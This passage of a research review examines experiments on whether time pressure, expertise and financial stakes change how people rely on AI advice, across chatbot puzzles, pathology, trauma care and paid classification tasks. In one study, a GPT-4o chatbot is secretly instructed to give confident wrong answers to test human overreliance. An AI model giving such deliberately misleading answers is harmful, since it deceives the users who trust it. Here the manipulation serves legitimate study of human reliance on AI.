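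### Thirty seconds with a chatbot

In all of these experiments, people received advice whether or not they wanted it, whereas chatbot users choose when to ask. In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this with seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

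Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short, confident explanation. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of thinking for themselves.

Their first study had no deadline. Of 359 people in a university laboratory, 238 had the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include questions on which they didn't consult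 it. Average confidence was 77% for people with the chatbot and 65% for people without it.

In their second study, Shaw and Nave assigned 228 people to a 30-second countdown on every question and 257 to no limit, so experience with one condition could not affect answers in the other. Contrary to their expectation, the countdown did not increase reliance on the chatbot. People consulted it on 49.9% of questions with the countdown and 53.9% without. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the countdown and 74.6% without.

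With a time limit, the rate at which people followed right advice dropped from 80.3% to 67.4%. Without a limit, people were about 6 points more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice, and with a limit they were about 5 points less likely. If this change were real, it would mean that time pressure made people worse at telling right advice from wrong by increasing underreliance, with no rise in overreliance. But the test for a difference between right and wrong advice was not significant (p = 0.10), and Shaw and Nave conclude that there is no reliable evidence of one.

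The study's design is another reason for caution, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, which a hurried person is likely to think of anyway. People who run short of time and go with their first thought will agree with the AI when it is wrong and disagree when it is right, without weighing its advice, and that alone could produce the pattern in the figures. Running out of time also counted as a wrong answer. Typing a question to a chatbot takes up much of the 30 seconds, so some people may have received correct advice too late to enter it.

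Shaw and Nave also claim that accurate AI reduced the effect of the deadline. Over their three studies combined, access to correct advice made people more accurate, but time pressure still lowered their accuracy by 13.5 points, the same drop as without AI. The claim is based on a comparison between people who consulted the chatbot at least twice and people who used it once or not at all. Frequent users' accuracy on questions with correct advice fell from 80.0% to 71.3% under the limit, whereas the others' overall accuracy fell from 51.5% to 34.0%. But people chose how often to consult the chatbot, and the frequent users trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less, so the two groups may also have differed in how they handle a deadline. On questions with wrong advice, frequent users' accuracy was 20.4% without a limit and 12.1% with one.

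Shaw and Nave's third study tested bonuses and feedback instead of a time limit. They gave 238 people 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every question whether they were right. Another 212 people got no bonus and no feedback. Among people who consulted the chatbot, bonuses and feedback raised the rate of following its right answers from 87.6% to 92.2% and cut the rate of following its wrong ones from 80.0% to 57.7%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 8 points to about 35, a much larger change than the time limit produced.

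Accuracy rose from 68.5% to 81.0% when the AI was right and from 30.7% to 45.5% when it was wrong. It also rose from 42.4% to 64.2% on a question that participants answered without the chatbot, so at least some of the gain came from solving the problems better themselves. It is impossible to tell how much the money contributed, because feedback also told participants whenever they had just followed a wrong answer, which gave them a good reason to check the next one whether or not they were paid. Participants could earn money but lost none for errors, so the study did not test the threat of losing money.

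### Ten minutes or thirty for an essay

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a longer task. Its 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer over water it had contaminated. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents of varying reliability and write an essay explaining their decision. In a pilot without a time limit, people took about 20 minutes. Participants could use a GPT-4o chatbot, which had access to the documents, for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

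With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. The essays were scored mainly by counting valid arguments and references to the documents, and the average score was 3.80 with early access, 3.49 with constant access and 2.75 with no chatbot. People who got the chatbot only at the end did no better than those without it. With 30 minutes, people who started without the chatbot tended to do better than those who had it from the start. Those who had it from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

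The experiment did not measure overreliance. Zhi and colleagues found no case in their tests where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so participants had little or no wrong advice to reject. As in the alien task, early help was most useful to people who were short of time. Working alone first can guard against wrong advice, but it used up time that the 10-minute group needed.

### Four seconds to decide on a drone strike

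Salatino and colleagues tested much tighter limits on people with some relevant training. They had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels act as drone operators and decide whether to attack a group of enemies, given the risk to civilians, allies and infrastructure. Participants had 15 seconds per decision in some blocks and 4 seconds in others. They worked both with and without AI recommendations, which appeared after they had looked over the scenario but before they decided.

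Salatino and colleagues predicted that the shorter limit would make people rely more on the AI and so change their decisions, but their results show no such change. The only factor they report as affecting how often participants attacked is the type of scenario. Participants attacked 95.8% of the time when an attack was clearly justified, 1.8% when it clearly was not, and 60.3% in the morally difficult cases.

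People did feel slightly less responsible under the shorter time limit. On a scale from −100 to 100, their ratings averaged 70.8 with a 4-second limit and 73.3 with a 15-second limit. The AI made a larger difference, with average ratings of 69.1 with its recommendations and 75.2 without them. Salatino and colleagues take the drop under time pressure as support for the idea that hurried people may rely too much on automation. But people can feel slightly less responsible for a decision without changing it, as apparently happened here.

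The experiment also does not show that time pressure leaves overreliance unchanged. The rate of attack would reveal overreliance only if the AI had often recommended the wrong choice, and Salatino and colleagues do not report how often people followed wrong recommendations. Almost everyone made the right choice in the clear-cut scenarios, which left little room for time pressure to have an effect. The published statistics imply that the analysis of attacks covered only 28 of the 36 participants, and the paper does not explain why the others are missing. The same people also worked under both time limits, so carry-over from one to the other could have hidden a difference.

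### The experiments compared

Among the experiments in this table, only the alien and chatbot-puzzle ones measured the following of poor advice directly. The last column gives the effect of having less time.

| Study | Task | Time limit | When the advice appeared | Measure | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, alternating blocks | Alien medicines | Recommended 60 seconds, or no timer | With the puzzle | Overreliance rate | 51% to 56%, not significant |
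| Swaroop and colleagues, separate groups | Alien medicines | Recommended 60 seconds, or no timer | With the puzzle | Overreliance rate | 41% to 59%, significant |
| Swaroop and colleagues, separate groups | Alien medicines | Recommended 60 seconds plus 20 to reconsider, or no timer | After a first answer | Overreliance rate | 36% to 44%, within the range of chance |
| Cao and colleagues | Spatial reasoning, estimating counts | Shorter or longer time before the first answer | After a first answer | Following of advice | Depended on the task |
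| Cao and colleagues | Spatial reasoning, estimating counts | Shorter or longer time for the final decision | After a first answer | Following of advice | Less following |
| Shaw and Nave | Reasoning puzzles | 30 seconds, or no limit | When people asked for it | Following of wrong advice | 74.6% to 72.3%, no reliable change |
| Zhi and colleagues | Essay on a council decision | 10 or 30 minutes | Early, throughout, late or never | Essay score | Chatbot access from the start became a help |
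| Salatino and colleagues | Simulated drone strikes | 4 or 15 seconds | After the scenario, before the decision | Rate of attack | None reported |

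## Does time pressure affect trained professionals in the same way?

Most participants in the experiments so far, apart from Salatino and colleagues' cadets and officers, had no training for the task. Professionals might cope better with a deadline because they know the work and often do it in a hurry. The most direct evidence comes from one experiment with 28 pathology specialists, who seemed to give AI advice more weight when a timer was running but did not adopt wrong advice more often.

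### One experiment, three papers

The team behind this experiment has written three papers about it. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) gave the first results in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, published in final form in 2025, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI advice reinforces specialists' own mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) extends the first paper. All three report that 31 people started and 28 finished, and the two longer papers give identical breakdowns of age, gender and experience, so the three papers almost certainly analyze the same 28 people.

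Participants looked at images of stained tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation when a sample contains too little tumour DNA. Pathologists usually estimate it by eye because counting takes too long. Their estimates often disagree. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and 15 had more than 15 years' experience. They took part without pay.

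They first judged 20 images without AI. Two weeks later they judged the same images with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, ten of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after three-quarters of the time had passed, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended. The researchers chose ten seconds because the fastest person in their pilot test averaged ten seconds per image.

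The researchers used a working AI model that detected cells and calculated the percentage, rather than planting wrong advice. They had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images, and most of the images in the experiment came from two other collections. About half of its results were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. Participants therefore saw realistic mistakes, but the researchers could not control how often participants received wrong advice after making a correct first estimate.

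### More weight on the advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* reports that the average weight of advice rose from 0.48 without the timer to 0.54 with it (t(27) = 2.55, p = 0.017). This is a normalised version of the measure, which always falls between 0 and 1:

Normalised weight of advice = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that the formula uses the size of each difference and ignores its direction. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI says 60%, and she ends at 30%. She has moved away from the advice, so the ordinary formula gives −0.5, but the normalised one gives 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.25.

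This is a problem when two weeks separate the estimates, because some changes that have nothing to do with the advice count as a response to it. The same was true in Johnson's experiment, where people also judged every case twice. If hurried estimates vary more, the score could rise without any change in reliance.

A second analysis in the same paper accounts for the direction in which estimates moved. It treats each final estimate as a mix of the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's figure. Under time pressure, the AI's share rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the first estimate's share fell from 0.57 to 0.50. However, both estimates are based on the same image, so an accurate AI figure would partly predict the pathologist's second estimate even if she never saw it. If a hurried first estimate is less reliable, it predicts her second one less well, and the analysis may attribute the difference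 to the AI's influence. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how much of the change was ordinary variation. A real rise in reliance is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

### Did they follow wrong advice more often?

Weight of advice does not account for whether the advice was right, so a higher weight does not by itself show overreliance. The table therefore also gives the size of the specialists' errors.

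| Result | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Normalised weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right first estimates overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Estimates were closer to the truth in the AI round, and they improved slightly more under time pressure (3.1 points) than without it (1.8 points). That difference could be chance (p = 0.46), but these averages show no sign that the extra weight on the advice did harm overall.

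To study wrong advice, the researchers classed each percentage estimate as right or wrong using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA sequencing requires. An estimate was right if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true figure. They then counted the cases in which a person's first estimate was right, the AI's was wrong, and the person's final estimate was wrong. There were 19 with the timer and 19 without it, about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates in each condition. In another 29 cases, right advice corrected a wrong first estimate.

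The counts are identical, but with so few cases, the true rates could differ by about four percentage points in either direction. The 7% is also a share of all estimates, including those where the advice was right or the person was wrong from the start, so it understates how often wrong advice led people to abandon a correct estimate. The threshold also hides some large mistakes. If the true figure is 30% and wrong advice moves someone's estimate from 30% to 50%, her answer still counts as right.

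Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe, since the average error in the overturned cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. They did not test this difference for statistical significance, and errors varied so widely within each group of 19 that it could easily be due to chance.

An appendix to *Stuck on Suggestions* compares good and poor advice without using the threshold. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 in the final estimate when it was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that the specialists could tell good advice from poor, but it probably exaggerates how well. When the AI was closer, their own first estimates were often far off, so a fresh look would tend to bring them closer to the truth, and often to the AI's figure as well. The appendix does not separate timed from untimed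 estimates, so it can't show whether the timer affected how well they told good advice from poor.

### When the AI repeats a person's mistake

False confirmation occurs when wrong advice supports a mistake someone has already made. A pathologist who estimates 50% for a sample that is really 30% may feel surer of her figure when the AI estimates 55%. RAIR and RSR exclude such cases. Rosbach and colleagues take the idea from a study by Rosenbacke, in which doctors used AI advice to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong diagnosis once the AI had confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors in the study.

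Rosbach and colleagues expected the timer to strengthen this effect, but concluded that the timer weakened it. They took cases in which the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, and compared how far people were from the AI's estimate before and after seeing it. For each 10 points of initial distance, about 6.5 remained without the timer and about 5.6 with it.

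This comparison does not isolate false confirmation. Someone who always moves 40% of the way towards the advice will have 60% of the distance left, whether or not the AI agrees with her. The smaller remaining distance under time pressure may therefore be another measure of the greater weight on advice.

The researchers recognise that this analysis is not enough, so they ran a second one. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate when it was wrong in the same direction as the first estimate and within 15 points of it, compared with 0.43 when it was more than 15 points away. People were also more confident when the AI was close, at 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24. This is better evidence that agreement makes wrong advice more persuasive, although the researchers chose the cases partly based on the final estimate. They did not run the second analysis separately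 for timed and untimed images, so it is unknown whether time pressure makes false confirmation worse.

### Emergency decisions against the clock

Trauma teams face tighter deadlines than most pathologists. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* tested 35 medical providers from surgery, emergency medicine and critical care on 12 simulated cases of injured children. The experiment shows how trained people used advice under time pressure, but because every case had a time limit, it cannot show whether the pressure changed how they used it.

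For each case, participants listened to a report of about a minute and a half and had to answer no later than 30 seconds after it ended. They decided, among other things, whether the patient needed a blood transfusion and whether the patient needed brain surgery. Three cases came without AI support. In another three, a display summarised the patient's vital signs and injuries during the report. In the remaining six, the display also showed a recommendation for or against each treatment after the report ended. The researchers controlled the recommendations, and each participant received 12, three of them wrong.

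With information and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone did not significantly improve decisions, but the two kinds of display also did not differ significantly, so it is unclear how much the recommendations added. Final answers that people chose while the report was still playing, before any recommendation appeared, were right 64% of the time in the recommendation cases and 55% of the time in the information-only cases. In the recommendation cases, some people later corrected wrong early answers, which removed those answers from this count, but there were too few corrections to explain the whole gap.

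The published counts allow a rough calculation of RAIR and RSR. In 66 decisions, participants had chosen the wrong answer before a right recommendation appeared, and they switched in 15 of them, a RAIR of 23%. In 31 decisions, they had chosen the right answer before a wrong recommendation appeared, and they kept it in 29, an RSR of 94%. These providers seldom gave up a right answer because of wrong advice, but they also ignored most of the advice that would have corrected them. In another third of the decisions with recommendations, they had moved on before the recommendation appeared.

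Cao and colleagues similarly found that people with little time for a final decision tend to keep their first answer. But experts may keep their first answers even with plenty of time. Twelve of the 35 providers said they had ignored the recommendations, some because they did not trust the system and others because they thought its advice lacked nuance.

### What expertise may change

Experts often have a better first answer, and they may be readier to defend it. In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants gave the AI's advice less weight. The normalised weight of advice fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-step experience scale, which ran from under five years to over 15. Only two participants were on the lowest step. The analysis also left out the timer, so it can't show whether experience protects people from the effects of a deadline.

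Radiology studies suggest that experience partly protects against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms that came with suggested ratings, which they believed were from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

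Experts can also rely on AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A deadline that led such radiologists to rely more on the AI could improve their decisions.

Recent radiology experiments tend to vary the advice but not the time available. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 sets of brain scans with and without AI. The AI raised at least one false alarm in half of the sets. The experiment can show how false alarms affect radiologists, but not whether less reading time would make the effect worse. Studies that vary both the advice and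 the time limit seem to be rare outside pathology.

Practised routines may help professionals under pressure, though perhaps not with judging advice. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US emergency medical services clinicians, who described falling back on their training under stress. The researchers cite a simulation by LeBlanc and colleagues in which stressed paramedics still completed well-rehearsed checklist steps but communicated less well and remembered less of the case. Most clinicians have not yet practised deciding whether to believe an AI, so stress may impair that skill too.

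Routines also depend on the kind of deadline. Pathologists usually have a certain number of samples to get through, with no time limit for each one. They can save time on easy samples and spend it on hard ones. A ten-second timer on every image discourages this, so the experiment may overstate the effect of an ordinary busy day.

Real responsibility could make professionals rely on AI advice either more or less. Some trauma providers in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* worried that they could face legal consequences if they overrode the AI and the patient did badly. One surgical resident said they might be more afraid to contradict the AI in real time, because they would assume its training reflected the best standard of care. But clinicians are liable for their own decisions, which gives them a reason to check advice before acting on it. Participants in both experiments knew that no patient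 would be harmed.

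## Does the threat of losing money improve the use of AI advice?

In October 2024, Haduong and Smith released the first version of a paper, claiming in its title that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decision making. In 2025 they ran a new experiment, found no such improvement, and changed the title to claim only that pressure has an influence. Other researchers' results also conflict. In one large set of experiments, people who lost money for errors followed wrong advice less often, but in a small experiment, people with a bigger bonus at stake followed it more often.

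### The first version's case for pressure

For their first experiment in 2024, Haduong and Smith kept data from 85 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers judged hotel reviews with AI advice. Some received a flat sum. Others lost part of a bonus for each error, 80 cents on high-stakes reviews and 10 cents on low-stakes ones.

The claim of an improvement rested on two comparisons. Workers with 80 cents at risk on high-stakes reviews took up right advice more often (higher RAIR) than workers on flat pay, who had no money at risk. They also resisted wrong advice more often (higher RSR) on high-stakes reviews than on low-stakes ones, but no more often than workers on flat pay. The reported effect sizes were very small, at about 0.02, and accuracy stayed at 48% to 49%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

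Low-stakes reviews are a poor baseline for measuring the effect of higher stakes. A worker who can lose 80 cents on one review and 10 cents on another has good reason to save her attention for the first. She could then resist wrong advice less often on the 10-cent reviews without resisting it more often on the 80-cent ones, which would still look better by comparison.

Haduong and Smith's regressions fit this reading. In the combined data from this experiment and a second one, workers on flat pay had a higher RSR than workers with a bonus at risk (0.10 against 0.07, p < 0.05). The flat-pay workers also had a lower RAIR (0.06 against 0.08), though that difference could be due to chance. If anything, the penalties seem to have made people slightly more willing to follow advice in general, without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

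By the usual definitions, a RAIR of 0.08 and an RSR of 0.07 would mean that workers switched to right advice 8% of the time and to wrong advice 93% of the time, which is hard to believe. Haduong and Smith may have divided by a larger number of cases than the usual formulas do. Whatever the reason, these scores can't be compared with those from other studies.

The second experiment, with 76 workers, added explanations that highlighted the words behind the AI's prediction. Accuracy was 49%, and the highlights made no detectable difference to accuracy, RAIR or RSR.

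Haduong and Smith also filtered both samples heavily, rejecting about 75% of submissions. Strict filtering is common on Mechanical Turk, where many workers rush or use software to answer. But if the penalties made some careless workers try harder, more of those workers would have passed the filter in the bonus group than in the flat-pay group, and the two groups would no longer have been alike.

### A new experiment and a new title

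Haduong and Smith's 2025 experiment, the one with the 30-second timer and the 80-cent deduction, used a new sample and a new design, in which each participant worked both with and without payment pressure. People took longer over their decisions when errors cost money, but their reliance on the AI did not become more appropriate overall, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. RSR fell under payment pressure among participants who saw no explanations and among those who saw explanations written by ChatGPT. In the ChatGPT group, RAIR fell as well.

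The two experiments paid their comparison groups differently. In 2024, the comparison group received the same pay whether or not their answers were right. In 2025, it received 50 cents for each correct answer, so participants had a reason to try even without the penalty. The 2024 experiment could therefore have detected a benefit of having any money at stake, which the 2025 experiment could not. But the 2024 differences were small, and one of them depended on the low-stakes reviews, so chance is a simpler explanation.

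### A deadlier disease and a bigger bonus

In *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?*, Johnson (2025) raised the stakes through both money and a story. Participants examined X-rays of virtual creatures for an invented bone disease. A creature had the disease if its X-ray showed at least two of four signs, which included a strongly bent spine and stretched-out arms.

The low-stakes group learned that the disease was mild and the treatment simple, and could earn a bonus of up to £1.50. The high-stakes group learned that the disease was life-threatening and that its invasive, costly treatment caused severe distress to misdiagnosed creatures. This group could earn up to £4.50 and saw on-screen reminders of the bonus and the consequences of a mistake.

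The two bonuses also had different targets. Low-stakes participants got the full amount for 75% accuracy and part of it for anything above 60%. High-stakes participants needed more than 90% for the full amount and at least 75% for any of it. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 70%, which would have earned a partial bonus in the low-stakes group and no bonus in the high-stakes group.

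During practice, participants saw the correct diagnosis next to the AI's, so they could notice that the AI was right on 14 of the 20 X-rays. This gave people in the high-stakes group a clear reason to look for the AI's mistakes. Johnson expected them to follow wrong advice less, partly because Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in a study using maze puzzles, had linked higher stakes to more appropriate reliance.

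Among the 52 people in the analysis, the overreliance rate was significantly higher in the high-stakes group than in the low-stakes group (r = 0.27). When people had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, they kept their right answer 33% of the time at high stakes and 42% at low stakes (relative self-reliance, p = 0.054). There was no clear change in accuracy or in how often people who had been wrong on their own switched to the AI's correct answer (relative AI reliance).

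The high-stakes group took more care, at least as measured by time. The groups worked at similar speeds without AI, but with AI advice, high-stakes participants took longer than low-stakes participants (d = 0.44). The two groups reported similar attitudes, with median ratings of five out of five for the importance of accuracy and 3.75 for trust in the AI.

The rise in overreliance is weak evidence on its own. With 52 people, an effect of 0.27 only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the other reliance rate did not differ between the groups. Johnson recruited 60 people and excluded seven who finished in under 20 minutes and one whose data were corrupted. That left 28 people in the high-stakes group and 24 in the low-stakes group. If the groups started out the same size, the low-stakes group lost six people and the high-stakes group lost two. Excluding more people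 who hurried from the low-stakes group could have made the rest of that group look more careful than the high-stakes group.

### When longer thought stopped helping

Johnson's 2026 paper on the experiment, *Raising the Stakes*, examined whether people who took longer used the advice better. At low stakes, they resisted wrong advice more often. A given increase in decision time multiplied the odds of keeping a right answer by 3.09, which would raise a 50% chance of keeping it to 76%.

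At high stakes, participants who took longer were no more likely to resist wrong advice. The model multiplies the low-stakes figure of 3.09 by 0.32 to get the high-stakes figure, which is about 1, so extra time made no difference to the odds. These results do not show that longer thought made high-stakes participants more likely to follow wrong advice.

People under pressure may have spent the extra time unproductively. But Johnson did not assign how long people spent thinking, so those who chose to take their time at low stakes may simply have been more diligent. If high stakes made nearly everyone slow down, time would no longer distinguish diligent people from the rest, and the link would vanish even if thinking was as useful as before.

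### Why larger stakes ought to help

There is a theoretical reason to expect the opposite of Johnson's result. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that checking advice takes effort, so a sensible person will sometimes follow an AI even when her own judgement is better. It extends a model by Bansal and colleagues in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out her own.

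Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right, and P_H the chance that she would be right if she did the work. A right answer earns her a reward γ, a wrong answer costs her a penalty β, and working out the answer costs effort worth λ. Her expected payoffs are:

Accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

Work it out: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

She does better by accepting whenever the first is at least as large as the second. Rearranging that comparison gives the rule:

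Accept if P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

The last term is how much worse than her the AI can be and still be worth following, and it shrinks as the stakes grow. In Haduong and Smith's 2025 baseline condition, γ was 50 cents and β was zero. Suppose a participant has a 70% chance of judging a review correctly and values the effort of judging it at 6.5 cents. The margin is 6.5 ÷ 50, or 13 percentage points, so she should accept advice from any AI with at least a 57% chance of being right. An 80-cent penalty raises γ + β to $1.30 and cuts the margin to 5 points, so she should accept advice only if the AI has at least a 65% chance of being right.

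Under this model, larger stakes reduce overreliance that comes from saving effort. They should not increase underreliance, because the threshold for accepting advice never rises above P_H, so she still accepts advice from an AI that is more likely to be right than she is. However, the model assumes that she knows both probabilities. A larger penalty does not help a participant who cannot tell whether she or the AI is more likely to be right about a review. The model also leaves out anxiety and the possibility that people make worse judgements when more is at stake.

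### Ten cents for every wrong answer

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran the largest direct test of a penalty, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

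Three of their studies, with 812, 843 and 853 people, varied whether people had AI advice and whether they had money at stake. Where money was at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong answer cost 10 cents and declining to answer cost nothing. In the other groups, answers had no effect on pay. In Study 2, the payment rule appeared only at the start. In Studies 3 and 4, it also appeared with every question. Study 4 displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of letting people request it.

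The first figure in each table cell is for people with no money at stake, and the second is for people who could gain or lose 10 cents per question. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and refusals.

| Study | AI advice | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | On request | 10% to 17% | 1% to 2% | 89% to 81% |
| Study 2 | None | 28% to 33% | 17% to 21% | 55% to 46% |
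| Study 3 | On request | 11% to 16% | 2% to 8% | 87% to 76% |
| Study 3 | None | 28% to 27% | 32% to 41% | 40% to 32% |
| Study 4 | Automatic | 7% to 14% | 1% to 7% | 92% to 79% |
| Study 4 | None | 27% to 27% | 35% to 39% | 38% to 34% |

With money at stake, people who had access to the AI gave more right answers in all three studies. They also requested advice less often, on average 4.93 times instead of 5.44 over the six questions in Study 2, and 4.53 times instead of 5.27 in Study 3. Since the available advice was the same in every group, Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the payments made people less willing to rely on it.

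The researchers did not record whether participants looked up the answers elsewhere, which people might do more when money is at stake. But if searching explained the gains in accuracy, people without AI advice should have improved too. They did in Study 2, but in Studies 3 and 4 the payments raised accuracy only among people with AI advice. That pattern fits the idea that people rejected more of the AI's answers. The accuracy analyses were exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to them in advance, but the gain among people with AI advice appeared three times.

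The effect was small compared with the harm from the advice. In Study 3, people with AI access and money at stake got 16% of questions right and 76% wrong, which works out to an average loss of 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents. Anyone could have avoided a loss by declining every question, but people with AI access declined only 8%. In Study 2, people with money at stake were almost as confident as those without, rating their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 compared with 75.9.

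Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI could not have been sensible delegation because it was usually wrong, but people have to decide before they know whether the advice is right. The researchers also tested three stronger models on the questions. All three got the hardest question wrong but were often right on the others. A participant who had asked such models about films before would have had some reason to trust the AI's advice.

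The studies also cannot show whether the payments made people better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, because when nearly all the advice is wrong, a person who becomes suspicious of everything the AI produces does as well as one who has learned to spot its errors. The studies are good evidence that a small penalty and a small reward together can reduce overreliance, but they did not test the effect on underreliance.

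Marcoccia and colleagues compare their findings with a similar, older result on automated aids. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reduced overreliance by holding people accountable for accuracy. Johnson's later experiment is the main exception, although its participants could win a bonus and lost nothing for an individual error.

### Rewards for accuracy without a penalty

In several other recent experiments, people earned money for good decisions but lost none for bad ones. These experiments help show whether higher stakes generally make people follow advice less.

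In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024), almost 1,500 people estimated prices with the help of an algorithm. An abstract of the same study, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, reports that financial incentives consistently led to more reliance on the algorithm than fixed pay did. In contrast, earlier experiments by Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990) had found that incentives encouraged people to put in unproductive effort of their own instead of using a helpful aid.

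Relying more on AI is not always overreliance. Greiner and colleagues were interested in managers who hesitate to follow algorithms. A person who wants to earn more should rely more on an algorithm that estimates prices better than she does. Together with the film-question studies, their result suggests that money does not consistently push people towards the AI or away from it.

Shaw and Nave's third study comes closest to showing that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. People with bonuses and feedback followed a chatbot's wrong answers much less often. An article for managers by Wharton Executive Education (2026) credits both the incentives and the immediate feedback, but the study cannot separate their effects. The improvement was much smaller in the film-question studies, where people had money at stake but the researchers describe no feedback.

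Holstein and colleagues tested a more targeted reward. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, with the AI's answer and its confidence on the screen. Participants could accept the AI's answer or classify the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each correct classification. A second group earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus if they had classified the image themselves. A third group earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus if they had classified the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

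People accepted the AI's answer without trying to solve the image 51% of the time in the group without a bonus, and 13% and 20% of the time in the two bonus groups. The bonus groups also accepted it less often on images where the AI was better than people. Holstein and colleagues call this underreliance, but their measure overstates it because some participants chose to solve an image and then entered the AI's answer anyway to collect the bonus. On the images where the AI was better, accuracy was higher in both bonus groups (84% and 87%) than in the group without a bonus (81%).

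Overall accuracy was 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report that both bonus groups differed highly significantly from the no-bonus group, with t-values of about 6 and 5. With 60 people in each group, effects this small (d of about 0.1) would normally give a t-value of about 0.5. Their method, which weights participants by the precision of their scores, appears to overstate how certain the results are. The fall in acceptance is large enough to be credible despite this problem, but the one-point differences in accuracy are not.

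### How the experiments compare

The table covers the experiments that raised the stakes for accuracy. It leaves out Holstein and colleagues, who kept the maximum payment the same and changed what people had to do to earn it.

| Study | People | Lower stakes | Higher stakes | Effect on following wrong advice | Effect on following right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haduong and Smith, first 2024 experiment | 85 | Flat pay | Bonus cut by 80 cents per error | No clear change | Slightly more often |
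| Haduong and Smith, 2025 | About 300 | 50 cents per right answer | The same, minus 80 cents per error | No consistent improvement | No consistent improvement |
| Johnson | 52 | Up to £1.50, mild disease | Up to £4.50, deadly disease | More often | No clear change |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Studies 2 to 4 | 2,508, some without AI | No pay for accuracy | 10 cents gained or lost per answer | Apparently less often | Not tested |
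| Shaw and Nave, third study | 450 | No bonus or feedback | 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer, with feedback | Less often | More often |
| Greiner and colleagues | Almost 1,500 | Fixed pay | Financial incentives | More reliance overall | More reliance overall |

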